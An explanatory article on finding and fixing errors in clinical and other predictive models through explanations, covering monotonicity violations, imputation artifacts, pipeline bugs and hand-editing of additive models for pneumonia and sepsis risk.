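# Debugging predictive models through explanations: finding and fixing non-monotonic predictions and other errors

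## What a monotonicity violation is and how explanations show it

Debugging a predictive model through explanations means looking for mistakes in how it uses its inputs, not just counting how often its predictions come true. A predictive model is a function that takes facts about a case, called features, and returns an estimate. A hospital's model might take a patient's age, temperature and blood pressure and return the probability that the patient has sepsis. A learning algorithm builds the function from training data, a collection of past cases with known outcomes, and the model then makes predictions for new cases.

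An explanation here is a curve or number that describes how a model's prediction depends on its features. Monotonicity violations are unusually easy to look for in explanations because experts know in advance which way the prediction should move when a feature changes. For example, a more advanced tumour should not raise a patient's predicted survival, and another missed payment should not lower a borrower's predicted risk. A model has a monotonicity violation if it breaks such a rule for even one pair of cases that differ only in that feature.

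### Why a good test score is not enough

Before training, developers usually set aside a random part of the data as a held-out test set. Because the model is built without this data, comparing its predictions with the outcomes in the test set gives a fair estimate of its accuracy on new cases of the same kind. A common score for yes-or-no outcomes is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

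D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe this procedure as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from the same source. The contract is useful, but it doesn't cover how the model arrives at its predictions, and that process can go wrong in two rather different ways.

Sometimes a model scores well by learning the wrong behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. The ink is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training images but has no valid connection with it when the model is used to help with diagnosis. Held-out images carry the same ink, so relying on it raises the test score too.

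The other problem is underspecification, where one training procedure can produce many models that score alike on test data but behave differently. A simulated epidemic is a simple example. In its early phase, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with two infectious days, so early case counts cannot distinguish them. D'Amour and colleagues show two settings that fit the early data identically but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. Which one the training procedure returns depends on the starting value of its search.

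This also happens with real data. The same team built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants, differing only in which variant they used from each cluster of near-duplicates. All of them did about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied widely on people outside that population, and the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.135. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), which trains sets of models to score similarly but behave differently elsewhere, concludes that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent.

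A model's AUC can fail to reveal monotonicity violations. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) reports a prostate cancer model, trained on 68,345 cases, with an AUC of 0.77. Its predicted survival should fall steadily as tumour stage or either of two other clinical measurements rises, but the curves go up and down. A second model, trained under monotonic constraints that force the expected direction, also scores 0.77, so AUC gives no reason to choose one over the other.

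### Monotonicity, dips and U-shapes

A model $f$ is monotonic in feature $j$, in the rising direction, if for any two cases $x$ and $x'$

$$x_j \le x'_j \ \text{ and } \ x_k = x'_k \text{ for every } k \ne j \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f(x) \le f(x').$$

In words, if one feature increases and all the others stay fixed, the prediction never falls, though it may stay level. Where experts expect the prediction to go down, the last inequality is reversed. Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, gives the example of credit scoring, where the predicted probability of default should rise with the number of past-due payments. Chen adds that a violation here is also unfair, since a borrower with more missed payments could be rated a lower risk than an otherwise identical borrower with fewer.

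The definition concerns the model and not the training data, and a model can fit monotonic data perfectly while breaking it. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, give a toy bank with five past applicants, whose loans never get smaller as income or the length of the current contract goes up. A small decision tree classifies all five correctly. For contracts shorter than 10 it grants a high loan from an income of 30,000 dollars upwards; for contracts of 10 or more it demands 50,000. Now take an applicant with no children and an income of 30,000. With a contract length of 9 the tree's answer is "high", and with a contract length of 10 it is "medium". That pair is the violation, and no applicant in the training data comes near enough to reveal it. (Sharma and Wehrheim call the definition above weak monotonicity, to set it apart from a strong version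 that lets the other features vary and from group versions that cover several features together.)

A violation can appear in a plotted curve as a local dip, a short stretch where the prediction moves against an otherwise correct trend. The whole relationship can also be reversed, as in pneumonia models that assign a lower risk of death to patients with asthma. But a curve that changes direction may be correct.

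Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, worked with a physician to examine a model that predicts sepsis risk in children. Predicted risk is lowest at normal body temperature and rises on both sides. This U-shape matches medical knowledge, because both fever and an abnormally low temperature are severe symptoms of sepsis. Between about 104 and 105.5°F, however, the curve has several small dips that do not fit what physicians know. A rule that risk must always rise with temperature would wrongly flag the left side of the U, so the rule should apply only above the normal range. Someone who knows the subject has to specify the expected direction and the range over which it holds, because neither can be determined from the curve alone.

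### What each kind of explanation can show

The most common of these curves is the partial dependence plot. To draw one for temperature, take everyone in a dataset, set every temperature to 95°F, leave all other features as they are, run the model on these altered records and average the predictions. Then do the same at 96°F, at 97°F and so on. For feature $j$ at value $v$, with $N$ cases,

$$\bar f_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(v,\, x^{(i)}_{-j}\big),$$

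where $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ stands for all the other features of case $i$. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed leaving out the averaging and drawing one line per case. Each line is an individual curve, in the literature an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. It traces what the model would predict for one particular patient at every temperature, with the rest of the record unchanged.

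An individual curve shows monotonicity violations directly. Any two points on it represent inputs that differ in only one feature, so if the curve falls where it should rise, the model has a violation. The partial dependence plot is the mean of the individual curves. If it dips, at least one individual curve must also dip, because an average of curves that never fall cannot fall. A plot without dips does not rule out violations, because rises in some curves can cancel out falls in others.

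Both plots have a weakness when features depend on one another. Setting one feature to every value in turn, regardless of the rest of the record, creates cases that could not occur, such as a newborn with the weight of a ten-year-old. The model still returns predictions for these cases, but the training data contained no similar cases to learn from. A dip that appears only among such cases counts as a violation under the formula but may never affect a real patient.

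Some models need no separate plotting procedure. A generalized additive model (GAM) is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature:

$$g(\hat y) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} f_j(x_j).$$

Here $\hat y$ is the prediction, $k$ the number of features and $\beta_0$ a constant. For a probability, $g$ is the log-odds, a rescaling that preserves order. Each $f_j$ is a shape function, the curve that gives one feature's contribution to the score at each of its values, such as the sepsis curve above. Because the terms add up, every patient's curve on the log-odds scale has the same shape and differs only in height. A dip in the shape function is therefore a violation for every patient, and averaging over patients cannot hide it. Some GAMs also include terms for pairs of features, and then the single-feature curve does not show the feature's full effect.

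An attribution is a number that measures how much one feature contributed to one prediction. The best-known attributions are SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based on a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players. The SHAP values for each case add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction. In an example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the average risk is 10% and a patient's risk is 15%. The five extra percentage points divide into +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medications.

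To calculate these numbers, imagine revealing the patient's features one at a time and recording how the expected prediction changes with each. The order of revealing affects the result, so SHAP averages over all orders:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

$F$ is the full set of features, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $j$.

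A single attribution cannot show a monotonicity violation. The +4 for blood pressure compares this patient with an average, so it does not show what would happen at a slightly higher pressure. Seeing that requires computing attributions for many patients and plotting each against the patient's blood pressure. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, made this practical for models built from decision trees, with an algorithm fast enough to explain whole datasets. They also point out that an attribution combines a feature's own effect with its interactions with other features, so the plotted points may slope downwards for reasons that have little to do with the feature on the axis.

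Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the cloud is good evidence of direction. Padmanabhan and colleagues advise against using SHAP to find the general relationship between a variable and predicted risk, and recommend partial dependence plots instead. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, report results that seem to contradict this advice. They turned SHAP values into a curve for each feature by sorting cases into bins by feature value and averaging the attributions within each bin. Then they summed the curves and measured how well the sum reproduced the model's predictions on unseen data. Partial dependence did slightly better when features were independent, as their theory predicts, but SHAP did better on 13 real datasets, where features depend on one another.

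But the same property that helps a method reproduce predictions can make it worse at showing direction. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example with the model $f = 100x + y$, which rises in both features. The data contain three equally common cases: $(x, y) = (1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The average prediction is 67.3. Working through the formula gives $y$ an attribution of about +16.1 for $(1,0)$ and about −7.9 for $(1,1)$. The attribution falls by 24 points even though $y$ is higher and the prediction has risen by one. This happens because $x = 1$ is less likely among the cases with $y = 1$, and $x$ has a hundred times the effect on the prediction. This form of SHAP includes in $y$'s attribution what the value of $y$ implies about $x$, so someone reading the plot would report a violation that does not exist.

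Another version of the method avoids this false alarm by replacing each absent feature with its value in one fixed reference case, instead of taking an expectation over the data. With this version, if the model's prediction never falls as a feature rises, neither does that feature's attribution, all else being equal. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property demand monotonicity. In Chen's proof, raising the feature changes each bracket in the sum by the difference between two predictions for cases alike except in that feature, and in a monotonic model no such difference is negative. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that every attribution depends on such choices, and ask researchers to report the reference case and the treatment of absent features along with the attributions. An analyst can also check a suspicious stretch of the plot by picking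 real cases from it, changing only the one feature in each and running the model again. If none of the predictions moves the wrong way, the trouble is in the explanation.

### Measuring a violation

People can disagree about a dip when they judge it by eye, so it helps to measure it with a number. Isotonic regression provides one by finding the curve closest to a given set of points that never changes direction. For a rising curve, you can do the calculation by hand. Wherever a value is higher than its right-hand neighbour, you replace both with their average, and you repeat this until no value exceeds the next.

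Suppose a model's average predicted risks for five groups of patients, in order of increasing severity, are 0.10, 0.20, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.30. The first two are in order, but the second exceeds the third, so both become their average, 0.18. That still exceeds the fourth group's 0.14, so the second, third and fourth groups all take the average of their original values, 0.167, and the risks no longer fall as severity increases.

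| Severity group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's curve | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Closest rising curve | 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.30 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.033 | −0.007 | −0.027 | 0 |

The distance between the two curves measures the violation. Squaring the differences and adding them gives about 0.0019 here; a curve that already rises throughout would score zero. Inouye, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Dependence Plots*, write the general form as

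$$U(\tilde f) = \min_{h \in \mathcal H} \int_a^b L\big(\tilde f(t), h(t)\big)\, dt,$$

where $\tilde f$ is the plotted curve between $a$ and $b$, $\mathcal H$ the set of all monotonic curves and $L$ a measure of distance such as the squared difference.

The same calculation can also repair the curve, since the closest rising curve can replace the old one. Wang and colleagues built it into their editing tool for additive models, which weights each point by its number of cases. In the example, if the fourth group had 300 patients and the second and third had 100 each, the pooled risk would be 0.156 instead of 0.167.

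The closest monotonic curve is not necessarily the correct one. The repair in the table raises the risk of the two groups in the dip, but it also lowers the risk of group 2, whose 0.20 may have been accurate. On a wholly reversed curve, every value exceeds the next, so the method pools them all and returns a flat line at the average. This removes the harmful direction without putting the correct one in its place. A legitimate U-shape also gets a large distance, quite possibly larger than that of a real dip. The distance is useful for ranking curves once an expert has said which direction to expect, and over what range.

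### From noticing to checking

Wang and colleagues complain that researchers have concentrated on making models interpretable and have written much less about how to act on the interpretations. Acting on them takes four steps, and an attempt can succeed at one step and fail at the next.

1. Notice the error. Somebody, or a search program, finds a pattern in an explanation that contradicts what experts know, and confirms it on the model itself by changing one feature and nothing else. It matters whether the explanation really did the finding. If people already knew about the fault, the explanation has only illustrated it.

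2. Find the cause. The same dip can come from a handful of odd records or from imputation, the filling in of missing values with an estimate such as the average. It can come from doctors who treated the sickest patients sooner, or from an arbitrary pick among equally accurate models. An explanation displays the pattern and is silent about its origin, so this step usually requires going back to the data and to the people who collected them.

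3. Repair the data, the model or its training. The choice should follow from the cause. Smoothing a curve that bends because of corrupted records leaves the records corrupted, and the next model trained on them may well bend again.

4. Check on new data. After isotonic regression the curve rises by construction, so its new shape is no evidence that the predictions have improved. Nor does the old test score settle the matter. Where the test data share the fault, a correct repair can even lower the score: a skin-cancer classifier that no longer relies on ink will probably do worse on inked images. The useful comparison is on cases that played no part in finding or fixing the error, from a setting where the original fault would have done harm.

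## A diabetes model that dips at average glucose: faults in the data pipeline

A model that predicts who will develop diabetes should assign a higher risk to patients with more glucose in their blood. *Interacting with Predictions* (Krause, Perer and Ng, 2016) describes a team of data scientists who worked on such models with Prospector, an interactive tool for drawing partial dependence plots. One of their models predicted a low risk at average glucose and a higher risk on both sides.

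Perer reports in *Data-Driven Healthcare* that the study involved 4,000 patients and five data scientists over four months. He contrasts Prospector with the usual report on a medical model, which lists the top features and their weights. Such a list gives glucose a single weight, so it cannot show a dip.

Prospector's view of the whole dataset shows a feature's partial dependence plot above a histogram of patients at each value. Its view of a single patient shows each feature as a bar, coloured by the risk the model would predict at each value, with a circle at the patient's own value. The user can drag the circle and watch the prediction change. In Perer's toy example, a patient with a body mass index of 22 and a glucose of 160 has a score of 0.95, which falls to 0.45 when the user lowers the two values to 20 and 140. Prospector can also sort the features by how much a change would help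 and mark a suggested new value for each. If the model's predicted risk dips at average glucose, Prospector could suggest that a patient with low glucose raise it to the average.

*Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) includes the partial dependence plot with the dip, which is near a glucose value of 105 according to notes by Virginia Tech's *Reading Group* (2019). The histogram below the plot shows that most patients have the average value, which would be unlikely in real measurements. Many patients had no glucose result, and imputation had given all of them the average of the known results. The partial dependence plot revealed the dip, but the clue to its cause came from the histogram, which describes the data and not the model.

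This is good evidence that the imputed averages produced the dip. The average depends on which patients are in the dataset, so a real drop in risk is unlikely to fall exactly there. A direct test would be to retrain the model without the untested patients and see whether the dip disappears. Krause, Perer and Bertini report no such test. They diagnose the fault but don't present a repaired model or scores from before and after a repair.

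### How untested patients bend the curve

In a hypothetical example, 600 patients never had a glucose test, and 4% of them go on to develop diabetes. Imputation gives all 600 the average glucose value, which groups them with 10 tested patients who actually have that value and whose risk of diabetes is 12%.

| Glucose | Tested patients | Their risk | Untested patients placed here | Their risk | Combined risk |
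|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below average | 10 | 11% | 0 | – | 11% |
| Average | 10 | 12% | 600 | 4% | 4.1% |
| Just above average | 10 | 13% | 0 | – | 13% |

The training data contain 610 patients at the average glucose value, with about 25 cases of diabetes, a rate of 4.1%. If no other feature separates the tested patients from the untested ones, 4.1% is the best single prediction the model can make. That is nearly right for the untested patients but only about a third of the true risk for the tested ones. The overall test score barely drops, because the 10 tested patients are less than 2% of the group and the test data contain the same imputed values.

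Krause, Perer and Bertini say the curve dips because the average value has no connection with the outcome, since so many patients have it only through imputation. That explains why the curve breaks at this point, but not why it breaks downwards. Suppose doctors had skipped the test at random, and the tested patients were split equally between low, average and high glucose, with risks of 5%, 12% and 31%. The untested patients would then have an average risk of 16%, which would push the curve up at average glucose. A dip suggests that the untested patients were healthier than tested patients with average glucose, as one would expect if doctors mostly order the test for people they are worried about.

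### The same fault in intensive care

*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes a dip of this kind in a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The model is an explainable boosting machine, a type of GAM that builds each shape function from many small decision trees. Its curves can show a jump at a single value that a smoother model might blur.

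The feature was the P/F ratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Risk should fall as the ratio rises, and patients with values near 1,000 are at low risk. But the curve drops sharply at about 323 and then climbs back. The dip occurs because 60% of patients had no measurement, and imputation gave them all the average of the others, 323.6. Chen and colleagues explain that clinicians can pinch a patient's fingertip and, if the colour returns quickly, they don't measure the ratio. The model therefore learned a low risk at 323.6 from a large group of people with healthy lungs, and it would give the same low risk to a patient with a measured ratio of 323.

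To find out why values were missing, Chen and colleagues also trained models to predict which ones would be. Urea results were more likely to be missing for patients with a normal temperature, which may be because doctors order fewer blood tests for people who seem well. The model for sodium predicted missing results almost perfectly, mainly from whether the patient had a bilirubin result, because the larger blood panel that includes bilirubin always includes sodium too. Explaining this second model, rather than the original one, helped to find the cause, but someone still had to know which tests laboratories run together.

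Filling in missing values with a feature's average can distort the curve at that average, so a program can search for the distortion there. Chen and colleagues measured how sharply each curve bends at every point and flagged about the most extreme 5%. If the feature's average falls at a flagged point, the imputation may be harmful. The program found four such spikes among 13 continuous features, including one for heart rate that the researchers had missed by eye. Random flagging would produce fewer than one match on average. The program cannot determine whether a spike harms anybody, so someone still has to examine the patients behind each one.

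### Repairs that keep the two groups apart

Redrawing the curve does not help here. Isotonic regression, weighted by the number of patients, would merge the 610 patients in the invented example with the 10 just below them and give them all a risk of about 4.2%. It would keep merging in lower groups until it reached people whose risk really was that low. The dip would become a long flat stretch, and the model would underestimate the risk of even more tested patients. Editing the curve by hand can work for other faults, but it fails here for a similar reason. As Chen and colleagues point out, low-risk and high-risk patients share one point on the curve, so no single value is right for both.

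A missing-value indicator, an extra feature that equals 1 if the patient had no test and 0 otherwise, separates tested from untested patients. In an additive model, the glucose curve can then stay at 12% for the average value, while the indicator lowers the log-odds by about 1.19 for untested patients, which turns 12% into 4%. The model can learn how to divide the effect between the two features only from the 10 tested patients, so some of the dip may survive training. An ordinary partial dependence plot would also set everyone's glucose to 160 and leave the indicator at 1 for 600 people, creating patients who have a test result but had no test. Drawing the curve from tested patients alone avoids this.

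Another option is to give missing values their own code, such as −1, so that a tree-based model can put them in a separate bin. Chen and colleagues recommend this for the P/F ratio. They argue from the mechanism and do not compare predictions for measured patients near 323 before and after the change, which would test the repair directly. In the invented example, about 120 of 1,000 tested patients with average glucose develop diabetes, but the faulty model would predict 41.

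A separate bin also allows a test of whether the values are missing at random. If they are, the bin's contribution to the score should be close to zero, which is the average for the whole population. Chen and colleagues tried this on artificial gaps in real patient data. When the gaps depended on other features, Chen's test detected the dependence in 89 to 91% of datasets, while Little's test, an established alternative, detected it in all of them. But when 20 or 30% of values were missing purely at random, Chen's test raised a false alarm in 0.5% of datasets, compared with 5.5 to 7% for Little's.

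Even when missing values have their own code, the model may have no data for part of the normal range. In a pneumonia dataset, 91% of patients had no recorded heart rate, and their heart rate was stored as zero. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125, the range for most healthy people. With no data there, the model connected the high risks on either side and added 0.22 to the risk score of anyone with a normal heart rate. It gave its lowest risk to patients whose heart rate was stored as zero. Earlier users of the dataset had not noticed the problem. The model would work well as long as hospitals left normal heart rates blank, but it would overstate the risk of healthy patients once a hospital began to record them.

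Missing-value indicators have the same weakness, because with either repair the model learns what a missing value means under current testing practices. A diabetes model with an indicator would learn that untested patients are mostly healthy. If the hospital later stopped testing for a reason unrelated to patients' health, such as a supply shortage, the model would treat untested patients with high glucose as low-risk.

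Chen and colleagues tried two more elaborate imputation methods, which can give each patient a different estimate based on their other features. MissForest predicts missing values with many decision trees, and the other method averages the most similar patients. Both spread the problem over a wider range of ratios. The unmeasured patients probably had true ratios near 1,000, but the methods filled in much lower values because they had to learn from patients whom doctors had chosen to measure. This lowered the predicted risk of sick patients with ratios anywhere from 0 to 800, and the fault became harder to spot without a single sharp dip.

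Chen and colleagues make such a fault visible by shifting the imputed values far out of the normal range before training, so that the model learns separate curves for patients with measured and imputed values. They then shift the imputed curve back and plot the two together. For the P/F ratio, the imputed curve lies well below the measured one, although both are supposed to describe patients with the same lung function.

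Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, show that imputation can distort explanations even when values are missing purely by chance. They deleted 40% of the values at random from data on 1,599 red wines and trained models to predict the wines' quality. The mean squared error was 0.41 with the complete data and 0.48 when the gaps were filled with averages, which also made alcohol, the strongest predictor, appear drastically less important. Multiple imputation, which fills the gaps many times with different plausible values and pools the results, reduced the error to 0.42.

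In simulations, Golchian and Wright also found that filling in missing values only once makes an explanation look more certain than it is, and that multiple imputation mostly corrects this. Multiple imputation would also stop untested patients from piling up at one glucose value, but it still estimates their values from the patients who were tested. If the doctor's reason for skipping the test is not in the data, all the estimates can be wrong in the same direction.

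### A flat curve and an input that never arrived

A pipeline fault can also make a curve flat. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes an open-source Google program that lets users edit a case, run the model again and draw individual curves or partial dependence plots. A researcher at a large technology company used it to load a model already in production and 2,000 cases from the test data, to see how different features affected the model's predictions. For one feature, the curve was completely flat for every case the researcher looked at.

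A flat curve does not violate monotonicity, so a program that searched only for violations would have passed this model. The researcher noticed the problem because they expected the feature to matter a lot. They found a bug in the code that had for some time kept the feature from reaching the model in production, although the model had received it in training. An evaluation run inside the training code could easily miss this bug, because the feature still reaches the model there.

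The flat curves narrowed the search but did not identify the bug. Each curve showed a single case, so averaging could not be hiding an effect. But the model might have learned to rely on a near-duplicate of the feature, in which case nothing needed fixing, or the feature might matter only for kinds of cases that the researcher had not opened. The researcher could confirm only from the code that the feature's value never reached the model. Wexler and colleagues report that the researcher fixed the bug, but not how much the predictions improved.

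In another of their cases, the first clue came from comparing two versions of a model rather than from a curve. The model predicts a patient's later value of a health measurement from an earlier one, and a software engineer noticed that the first version's predictions were almost always higher. The engineer plotted the training data and saw that the later value was almost always higher there too, which made no sense. The code that prepared the data had swapped the first and last measurements, so the model had learned to predict the earlier value from the later one. The error scores still looked reasonable because the same code had prepared the test data.

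The What-If Tool could easily miss a dip like the one in the diabetes model. By default, it calculates a curve at only 10 evenly spaced points between the lowest and highest values. For glucose values from 60 to 300, it would use 60, 87, 113 and so on, so the curve wouldn't show a dip confined to 105. Users can set a narrower range, but they need a reason to look near 105.

Not every suspicious curve comes from a fault. Wexler and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The network gives people with small capital gains a lower score than people with none, and people with large gains a high score. In a linear model they trained for comparison, the score rises steadily with capital gains, as one might expect. For one person, raising the gains from $3,411 to $20,000 lifted the network's score from 0.336 to 0.991, yet the most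 similar person whom the network classed as a high earner had no gains.

This looks much like the diabetes model, because one very common value does not fit the trend around it. In this data, 90% of people have capital gains of exactly zero. Wexler and colleagues treat the curve as a more nuanced relationship that the network has learned, and they may be right. But a zero could also stand for an unanswered question, in which case the curve would have the same kind of cause as the glucose dip. To find out, one would have to check how the census recorded missing answers.

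## Pneumonia and sepsis models corrected by hand

A curve can slope in the wrong direction even when every record is correct, because medical records describe patients whom doctors were already treating. The best-known example is a model that predicts a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trace the finding to a mid-1990s project that compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

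Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) notes in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

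The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed it, for example by removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, and if a network rated them low-risk for that reason, they might be sent home. So the project chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single weight, which the researchers could easily set to zero or make positive.

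### How treatment reverses a curve

Let $t$ be the treatment a patient receives. A model trained on hospital records estimates

$$P(\text{death}\mid x)=\sum_t P(t\mid x)\,P(\text{death}\mid x,t).$$

$P(\text{death}\mid x,t)$ is the risk under a given treatment, and it may well go up with every sign of illness. But $P(t\mid x)$, the chance that doctors choose that treatment, depends on the same signs. If a worse sign brings much better treatment, the sum can go down. Some invented figures show how:

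| | Share in intensive care | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths under other care | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 90% | 6% | 20% | 7.4% |
| Without asthma | 20% | 5% | 12% | 10.6% |

Asthma raises the risk of death under either kind of care, but patients with asthma die less often overall because hospitals send nine in ten of them to intensive care. A model that predicts a 7.4% death rate for these patients is right as long as hospitals keep doing this. If a hospital sends them home because of this prediction, 20% of them die. As with the surgical ink, learning the pattern improves the model's score on held-out patients, because they received the same care. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) therefore calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

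Twenty years after the original project, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with ten pairwise terms on one of its datasets. On 4,352 held-out patients, it had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. As expected, the model again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which was a new discovery. The researchers of the 1990s had missed these two patterns because their rule-learning program had produced no rules about them. Caruana's team believes the old neural network had also learned the chest pain pattern, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

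Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, and they would edit or remove both terms if further investigation confirmed it. They don't compare patients who received such care with patients who didn't, so this explanation is still a guess. It is better supported for asthma, because the intensive care admissions are known.

Caruana and colleagues point out that retraining an additive model without a feature changes the curves of any features correlated with it. Wheezing is one of the 46 features in the pneumonia data, so a model retrained without asthma could predict a lower risk for wheezing patients. Removing the asthma term from the finished model avoids that shift, though a correlated feature may already carry part of the effect.

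### Editing a curve with GAM Changer

Changing a model in this way used to require someone who could write code to adjust particular weights. Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, their editing tool for additive models, so that a physician could do it with a mouse. The user loads a trained model and a sample of cases into a web browser, and the tool draws one shape function at a time. The models in their two medical examples split each continuous feature into at most 256 bins and give every bin a single score, so the curve is a staircase. The user draws a box around some of the steps and chooses an operation:

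- Interpolating puts the selected scores on a straight line between the first bin and the last.
- Aligning flattens the stretch, by giving every selected bin the score of the leftmost bin, the rightmost bin or the weighted average.
- Deleting sets the selected scores to zero, which is the feature's average contribution over the training data.
- The monotonicity tool applies weighted isotonic regression to the selected bins, in either direction.

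Users can also drag scores up or down. None of these operations retrains the model, and changing one curve does not affect the others.

Interpolation and the monotonicity tool can give different results. Suppose five neighbouring bins with equal numbers of patients have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, and risk should rise from the first bin to the last. Interpolation gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The monotonicity tool gives 0.2, then 0.43 three times, then 1.0. Both remove the drop from 0.5 to 0.4, but interpolation also doubles the fourth score and replaces a fairly flat stretch and a sharp rise with a steady increase.

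After each edit, the tool recalculates the accuracy, the AUC and the number of errors of each kind. It can calculate these for all the loaded cases, for those in the selected bins or for a subgroup such as women. Another panel compares the selected patients with everyone in the training data on every other feature, and lists the features with the largest differences first. The user can then see when an edit will mostly affect one group.

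GAM Changer also saves each edit as a snapshot with a timestamp, an identifier and a message where the user can explain the edit. Users can return to any earlier version and must confirm every edit before saving the model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these features don't prevent someone from adding a harmful bias, by accident or on purpose.

### The sepsis edits

The sepsis model was built from the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital. It uses seven measurements, including temperature and blood pressure, and 83 keywords from the recorded reason for the visit, such as "fever" or "fall". Its AUC is 0.865 on the held-out fifth of the data. A physician on the team trained the model and edited it during a video call with three other researchers, using 5,000 randomly chosen training cases for feedback. In the table, respiratory rate and blood pressure are given as differences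 from the normal value for the child's age.

| Feature | Range | Original curve | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 95 to 96.5°F | Peak near 96°F | Straight line |
| Temperature | 103 to 104°F | Dip in a plateau | Flattened |
| Temperature | 104 to 105.5°F | Several small dips | Made monotonic |
| Respiratory rate | Below −21 | Risk falls as breathing slows further | Flattened |
| Respiratory rate | 7 to 40 | Risk fluctuates | Made monotonic |
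| Systolic blood pressure | Below −15 | Risk falls as pressure drops further | Raised to a score of 0.38 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 60 to 80 | Risk fluctuates | Straight line |
| Systolic blood pressure | Above 95 | Sudden rise | None |

The physician had in mind a particular child who might die because the model gave no warning at a temperature inside one of the dips between 104 and 105.5°F. The physician said, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

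For respiratory rate, the team used the monotonicity tool, which removed the fluctuations and left the curve's plateau between 8 and 28 nearly intact. They decided against a straight line from 7 to 40 because many children in the plateau have bronchiolitis or asthma. These children breathe fast but are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis, so a steady climb across the plateau would have erased useful information. A program given only the rule that risk should rise could not have chosen between the two edits, since both satisfy it.

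The outcome in the training data was whether a child received treatment for sepsis, not whether the child had it, which may explain the dip at 103 to 104°F. Wang and colleagues suspect that doctors first gave these children medicine to bring down the fever and waited to see whether it worked. If sepsis treatment then began after the period covered by the model, the records counted the child as untreated. The asthma pattern arose because treatment prevented deaths, whereas here a delay in treatment could give a sick child the same label as a healthy one.

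### The pneumonia edits

Wang and colleagues also edited a pneumonia model with an AUC of 0.853, based on the same 14,199 patients as Caruana's model. A machine learning researcher made the changes after discussing them with a physician.

Predicted risk rises with age but drops sharply after 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. Caruana and colleagues thought this drop was probably overfitting, meaning the model had learned chance features of its training data. They also mentioned that people who live this long may be unusually robust. Very few patients were over 95, and the uncertainty around the curve was wide enough that the risk could have been constant. The physicians were unwilling to withhold care on such weak evidence, so the team gave the oldest patients the same score as slightly younger ones.

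This edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool. Two of them had survived, but the edited model now predicted they would die, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004 (2/5,000). The tool also showed that the 28 were disproportionately women, as one would expect at that age.

Another edit smoothed a jump in predicted risk between the ages of 86 and 87. Wang and colleagues put the jump at 4.89% after converting the score to a probability, though its size depends on the patient's other features. For example, an increase of 0.2 in log-odds raises a 50% risk to 55% but an 11% risk only to 13%. The team worried that patients just below the jump would miss out on care, so they made the score follow a straight line from age 81 to 87.

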